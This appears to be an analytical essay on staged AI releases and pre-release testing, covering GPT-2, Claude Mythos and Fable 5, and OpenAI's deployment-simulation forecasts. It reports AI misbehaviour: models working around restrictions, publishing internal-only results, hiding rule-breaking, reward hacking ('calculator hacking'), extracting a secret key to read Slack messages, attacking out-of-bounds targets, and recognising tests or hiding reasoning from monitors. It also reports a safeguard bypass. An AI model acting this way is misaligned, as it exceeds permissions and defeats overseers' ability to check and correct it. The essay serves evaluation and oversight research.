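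This argument is plausible when consecutive systems are similar. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would fit that pattern. The statement itself says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

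Miles Brundage, who helped plan GPT-2's release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to the company's version of this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally, sharing lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. The 2019 paper, which Brundage co-wrote, supports this account. It attributes the delay to the risk of misuse and a wish to learn from smaller models before releasing larger ones, which is much the same reasoning as iterative deployment.

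Brundage's larger concern was that, by treating the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, OpenAI seemed to be setting a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

The burden of proof matters most when tests are weak. A test that would probably miss a harm will probably find nothing whether or not the harm exists. Given that result, a company that releases unless it finds evidence of danger will go ahead, while one that requires good evidence of safety will wait. But a heavy burden on the developer keeps a useful model from people while testing continues, and for a model as weak as GPT-2, that loss may have been greater than the danger. Brundage's objection is more persuasive for models that could cause severe harm before anyone noticed.

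OpenAI's statement does say that the company may confine some future models to secure settings or trusted users if their risks become unacceptable. An earlier OpenAI post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, said the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. Outsiders could check that promise more easily if OpenAI named an observation that would count as such a shift.

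Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. Mowshowitz defends the GPT-2 release as a test of whether the model was harmless, carried out while OpenAI could still switch it off. This is only partly right. OpenAI could hold back the next larger version, but it could not switch off the smaller ones because it had already published their weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computer.

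### Failures that appeared only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on a difficult problem for very long periods without help. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task, and once published results that staff had told it to share only internally. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused access.

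It then wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole session, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users also got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

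To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

Staged deployment worked well here. Someone could have wrongly inferred from the original evaluations that the model was safe for internal use, but OpenAI discovered the problems while few people were using it. The evidence for the repaired system is harder to judge. OpenAI designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so catching them again is an easier test than catching new ones. The company also published no failure rates and did not say what result would have kept the model suspended. One of the misses it graded as low severity did no damage only because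 a command timed out before it ran.

The weeks without a serious circumvention are new evidence, but their value depends on how much people used the model. If staff ran 300 independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, while 30,000 sessions would lower that upper bound to 0.01%.

Anthropic had a similar experience a few months earlier with Claude Mythos Preview. The company was worried enough about the model's abilities to introduce a 24-hour review before staff could use it widely as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. A small group ran about a dozen kinds of test and found no evidence that the model was pursuing hidden goals, and Anthropic released it internally on 24 February. Anthropic says in the model's system card, a safety report published with it, that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. It counted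 a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions.

Anthropic says the review missed this behaviour because its automated tests struggled to imitate very long sessions, the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures, and a small group could not reproduce the variety of ordinary work. The worst behaviour was also rare. Monitoring found clear cases of the model hiding its rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, 100,000 transcripts of ordinary use would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Testers can improve those odds by putting a model in situations likely to provoke misbehaviour, but only if they think of the right situations. OpenAI has since tried to forecast such failures by simulating deployment before release.

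In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, or work on making AI more powerful. Rare failures have more time to appear in two weeks than in one day, but extra time alone would not fix the problems Anthropic found with its first review. Testers would still need to run long and varied tasks during the wait, and the company would need to decide beforehand which findings would extend the wait.

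### Claude Mythos and time for defenders

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The model was extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, including previously unknown ones in every major operating system and web browser. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts this with GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back as a general precaution because it did not know what the effects would be. With Mythos, Anthropic had a specific danger in mind and evidence that the model could cause it.

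Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 founding organisations, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. The purpose was to let these defenders find and fix flaws before criminals had anything comparable. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. The partners' work could not show that the model would be safe if other people had access to it.

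In its May update on *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

Finding flaws, however, is only a proxy for making software safer, because a flaw remains open to attack until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Most of the others were still within the usual 90-day period before disclosure, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. A large backlog of known, unpatched flaws when a similar model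 reaches the public would count against this kind of staging, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing figures that would reveal one.

Anthropic had made general release conditional on much stronger safeguards, but had not specified a score they must reach. It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, had not required it to restrict the model. Anthropic restricted the model based on a judgement about cyberattacks, and would have to make another such judgement to lift the restriction.

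### The June withdrawals and government review

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with new safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity work. A small group of Glasswing partners received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of this kind.

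Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

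Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also saw no risk beyond what other public models already posed.

The report showed that someone could get past the safeguards, but Anthropic had said at launch that complete robustness was probably impossible. Anthropic's more important claim was that Fable 5 gave attackers no unique abilities. To refute that, someone would have to get past the safeguards and obtain help that no other available model could provide, which the report does not show if Anthropic's comparison is right.

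Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. If companies and governments also agreed in advance which scores should lead to a withdrawal, they would have the stopping rule they lacked in June.

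The government had begun to formalise its role on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing the most advanced AI systems. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the order provides for security vetting for up to 30 days before public release, and describes developers' participation as voluntary. NDTV Profit adds that officials and companies had 60 days to work out the framework.

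OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, went to about 20 partners on 26 June, before that deadline. The Next Web (2026) reports that the government had approved each partner by name, which went further than the voluntary review in the order. OpenAI said that the government had requested the limited preview and that testing would continue during it. OpenAI had judged that Sol, the most powerful version, did not cross the company's risk threshold, but acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools.

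OpenAI also objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* reports that the Commerce Department approved the public launch after CAISI ran additional tests, and that there were still no binding standards for releasing such models. The general release began on 9 July (Quartz, 2026).

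| Release | Who had access | What people tested | What would have stopped expansion | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The public, one size at a time; research partners for larger sizes | How convincing and detectable the text was, and whether misuse appeared | A partner's findings or malicious use, with no threshold | Study results, a detector and the weights |
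| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | A limited group inside OpenAI | Behaviour during long tasks | Serious misbehaviour, which led to a pause; no stated threshold for resuming | Examples and new safeguards, without failure rates |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations | How well it found flaws for defenders | Safeguards too weak for general release, with no stated score | A system card, and counts of flaws found and patched |
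| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The public for Fable 5; a few trusted partners for Mythos 5 | Whether Fable 5's safeguards held | A serious bypass, with no agreed scale of severity | A timeline, a comparison with other models and a blocking rate |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | About 20 government-approved partners | Security risks, partly through CAISI's tests | A refusal by the Commerce Department, with no binding standard | A description of the safeguards, but not the partners' names |

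The GPT-5.6 preview mainly kept the number of users small while CAISI's scientists tested the model. They could have run their tests without any customers using it. Limiting access is a sensible precaution if the tests might find something serious, but 13 days of use by selected customers would be poor evidence that the model was safe for everyone.

### Unrepresentative users, delayed harm and leaked weights

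Vetting makes early users less like the people who come later. Suppose one person in 1,000 would try to use a model for fraud. A random group of 1,000 early users would include about one such person, but a vetted group would probably include none. However long the vetted group uses the model without fraud, its record provides almost no evidence about what fraudsters could do with it. Testers can provide some of the missing evidence by acting as attackers, as the Amazon researchers did.

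A vetted group can provide better evidence about failures that start with the model, such as ignoring an instruction during a long task, because these can occur without a malicious user. The group's work should still resemble later use. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral third party choose the early users. This would cover a wider range of uses and give testers less reason to fear losing access if they reported unflattering results. In 2026 the companies still mostly picked their own testers, except for the GPT-5.6 partners, whom the government approved.

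Anthropic has widened access to Mythos in steps, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites cyberdefenders and life scientists to apply through verification programmes. This brings in more varied work, but the company still excludes the people most likely to cause deliberate harm. It is right to exclude them, but doing so means it can't treat their absence from the record as evidence of safety.

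Some harms also take longer to appear than a release stage lasts. If a model gradually made its users worse at checking their own work, a two-week preview could not show it, however many sessions it included. A longer preview would help only if somebody followed the same users over time and compared them with similar people who did not have the model.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, told Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. This resembles Koopman's objection to testing cars on public roads. A small first stage puts fewer people at risk, but the number of users is a poor measure of exposure for a model that finds unknown flaws in every major operating system, because a single user can do a lot of damage with it.

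A developer can reverse a release only if it has kept control of the weights. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within days because the model ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. In 2022, Stability AI began offering hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, and the company lost its chance to learn from the first stage before moving to the next. Mowshowitz argues that developers can responsibly be more aggressive with closed deployments because they have better options if something goes wrong.

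Even with closed access, a developer cannot reverse everything. OpenAI quickly took down the results that its long-running model had published, but other researchers had already used them in their own work. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and any filters or monitoring the developer adds later won't cover their copies. A developer that intends to publish weights should therefore test modified versions before the first public stage.

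## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour before release

Staged release reveals a failure only after someone has encountered it. OpenAI has tried to find ordinary failures earlier by giving an unreleased model conversations that people have already had with its predecessor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes this method and compares its forecasts with how the models behaved after release.

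### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Researchers draw a random sample of messages that users sent to GPT-5.2. They delete everything in the conversation after each sampled message, including GPT-5.2's reply, and have GPT-5.4 write a new reply.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any important ones. They finalise the instructions for a grader, another language model that decides whether a reply shows a given kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After the release, researchers run the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

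The simulation produces only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have responded or how a problem might build up. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments. This result may not hold for very long tasks, such as those in which OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved before the company paused it.

### Why a forecast can be wrong and a benchmark score can't

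Before each release, OpenAI also tests models on Challenging Prompts, real conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. GPT-5.2 gave hateful replies to 2.1% of the relevant prompts and GPT-5.4 to 5.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. The scores therefore do not show how often users receive hateful replies.

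The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000, up from 17.9 for GPT-5.2. The rate after release was 39.0, so the forecast correctly predicted an increase but was too low by a factor of about 1.6. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been too low by a factor of 2.2. Researchers also converted the Challenging Prompts score into a rate, using the relationship between scores and real rates for three earlier models. This gave 18.6, which was too low by a factor of 2.1.

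Sampling error probably doesn't explain the miss. If the researchers replayed all of their roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast was based on about 50 flagged replies, which gives a margin of error of about 7 per 100,000. The top of the resulting range, 32 per 100,000, is still well below 39.

A forecast is still not a safety claim, because it doesn't set a limit on how often the model may misbehave. OpenAI could accurately forecast a terrible rate. The measured rate would have refuted a claim that GPT-5.4 would give no more than 30 hateful replies per 100,000, but not a claim that it would give no more than 50. Williams and colleagues set no acceptable limits for the 20 rates they forecast. Their main hypotheses were about whether the simulation predicts better than simpler methods, so they mostly tested the forecasting method, not the safety of GPT-5.4.

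### What the researchers fixed in advance

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI prohibits, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

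OpenAI made 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases. The 40 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, meaning the researchers simulated those releases after the models were in use. Retrospective forecasts are weaker evidence because people can unintentionally adjust a method to fit known results.

The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 are better protected against hindsight. The researchers registered a set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already public. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The revised forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release the model.

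After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its registered figures. One had made the Challenging Prompts estimates less accurate. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting each mistake made the simulation look worse by comparison.

The table gives p-values for the two main hypotheses. Each is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better than the simpler method.

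| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against assuming no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not convincingly beat either alternative at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The corrected version beats Challenging Prompts, but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The hypothesis that the simulation would beat an assumption of no change failed at every stage. Williams and colleagues report these results openly, as pre-registration is meant to ensure.

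### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times across all the forecasts. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of forecast | Error if no change assumed |
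|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly, while Challenging Prompts did not cover this kind of misbehaviour. The simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose.

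The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time. That figure represents 12 of 13 cases, and covers only prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. Challenging Prompts got 7 of the same 13 right. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right about the direction 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

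Assuming that rates won't change doesn't predict a direction, so researchers can compare this assumption with the simulation only on the size of the errors. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues emphasise the large changes because those matter most to a decision about release. This is reasonable, but it favours the simulation, because assuming no change necessarily produces large errors when rates change a lot. Before a release, nobody knows which categories will change that much. For example, a developer who sees a forecast that harassment will fall by a third can't tell that this is one of the bad forecasts.

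### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is the study's main evidence that a simulation can reveal misbehaviour nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release after it had happened, and their automated audit found the behaviour. They conclude that running the audit before the release would have found it too.

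The audit found the only significant new misbehaviour that the researchers know of in ChatGPT during the period. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, since it rests on a single and fairly common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a third hypothesis, that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which supports the hypothesis if, as the researchers assumed, the audit detects every kind that appears at least 10 times.

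The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking, and it was too low by a factor of 21. The audit can evidently reveal a behaviour even if the simulation then measures it very badly. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

### Why the forecasts miss

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, or because people send the new model different messages from those in the simulation. To separate these two causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply to GPT-5.4's own conversations. Because people had sent these messages to GPT-5.4 itself, any gap between the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour must come mainly from the simulation.

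Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, OpenAI checked the newer simulation by testing how well it reproduced GPT-5.5's prohibited-content rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2.

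Changes in what people ask are harder to fix. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that. Using only the most recent conversations might help, but a new feature could still attract requests that nobody made before. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

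### Whether the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a problem for almost any test of behaviour. Replaying real conversations should reduce it, because they don't look like tests. The researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether complete conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including coding benchmarks and a mathematics exam, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of these tests recognisable.

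The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested. Such statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but 26.8% of the time in tests designed to catch a model scheming against its developers.

Those scheming tests come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and the independent evaluator Apollo Research. The paper found that models behaved covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated, so a good score from a model that recognises the test may overstate how well it will behave in use.

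Models' awareness of being tested had become a bigger problem by September 2026. In results included in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

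A model's awareness that it may be in a test could also make it look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds, so a model that attacks only what it believes is fake could still attack real targets. The institute was still studying how far the belief influenced Astra.

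The figures of 5.4% and 5.1% come from an easy case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. When OpenAI replayed coding sessions with Astra, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same sessions and 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic is rough because those sessions came from several models, but realistic messages clearly don't eliminate awareness of evaluation in every model.

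### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent that writes software may make hundreds of tool calls in one session to read files, run programs and contact other services. Researchers can't recreate every service as it was during the original session. They also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might delete or leak something during the test.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to invent the response to each tool call. To make the responses realistic, they gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model then saw a real session and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the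 time when the simulating model lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a strong result, but the simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, and a different judge might detect things that GPT-5.4 doesn't. A more reassuring result is that the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions.

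By September OpenAI was using the method to support a prominent claim about alignment. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, states that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

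The difference between 34 and 73 flags is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags are independent, the reduction is between about 30% and 70%. Astra still had 57% fewer flags after excluding sessions in which either model showed awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI adds that its internal coding differs from customers' use, so the result is a better guide to Astra's behaviour inside the company than outside it.

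### Reasoning that graders can read

The monitor that counted those flags relied on the models' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. Several of the 20 categories also depend on it. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue.

According to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore have occurred because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. To explain the whole drop, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. That seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, and OpenAI reports that highly destructive actions can usually be detected without the reasoning. It is more plausible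 for subtle offences, such as deliberately doing poor work, where the result looks the same as an honest mistake.

The evaluation-awareness figures have the same weakness. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, points out that Astra puts less into words than its predecessors, so its true awareness may be higher than measured. It also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers behind deployment simulation, as saying he is "deeply worried" by the trend.

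### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handled a billion messages a day would still produce 5,000 failures daily.

Larger samples only slowly lower the minimum rate of misbehaviour that can be detected. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the bias, but this works only if the old conversations include the kind that triggers the failure. Harms too rare or too grave to sample need a different kind of argument.

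The sample also excludes business customers, anyone who has opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which someone planning a crime might well prefer.

### What outsiders can check

The method needs private conversations that only the developer has, so the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

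Forecasts from WildChat are surprisingly good, given that its chats are two or three years old and mostly very short. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat even triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the rest. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonest behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

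Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic, the two rankings were almost identical. The judge was an OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. The agreement is puzzling because Petri uses invented scenarios to look for grave misbehaviour, while WildChat contains mostly ordinary chat. Both may be measuring how good a model is in general.

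Outsiders can use WildChat to make their own forecasts, but they can't check them unless the developer publishes what happened after release. OpenAI has not always been able to check its own forecasts either. After publishing some for GPT-5.5, it changed the simulation so much that, by its account, it could no longer compare them fairly with the real rates. It promised to make such checks a priority. A simple way to make them possible would be to keep the old grader running for one more release.

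For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies and a 40% rise in prohibited sexual content, from about 0.05% of replies to 0.07%. It judged that the rise did not materially change the model's risk. The forecasts are specific enough that anyone can check them against the measured rates, if OpenAI publishes those using the same grader.

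## Randomised trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

Replaying old conversations can't show what a user would do with a model's reply. This is a serious gap for one of the gravest worries about AI, that a model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A developer that releases a model with a good knowledge of biology claims, at least implicitly, that it won't help people to a dangerous degree. Researchers test this claim by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they had before.

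### Why written tests measure uplift poorly

Most biology tests for language models have the model answer written questions on its own, and models now do extremely well on them. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Developers could once cite low scores on these tests to help rule out the danger, because a model that scored below experts was unlikely to be much help. High scores are harder to interpret, because a novice may not be able to benefit from a model that can answer the questions correctly. Experts write the questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't use. A novice may also fail to notice a wrong answer, and some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are hard to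 learn from text.

In a 2026 study using eight written biology benchmarks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. Even on these written tests, though, they were less accurate than the models working alone.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

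Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to the AI group (77 people) or the internet group (76 people). Both groups could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They measured liquids, grew cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured a sample of RNA. They received goals but no instructions from the staff, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing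 the virus.

The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. After the laboratory work ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus needed for success, but they did so before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour either side. One funder, an AI industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The blinding also limits this possible conflict of interest.

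| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The AI group had a slightly lower completion rate for the core sequence but did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 only among regular attenders. This comparison is weaker because people chose whether to keep coming, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike. The researchers also tested four individual tasks without correcting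 for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

Hong and colleagues also counted how many people reached each of 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Together, these results suggest that the models gave some help, but probably not a lot.

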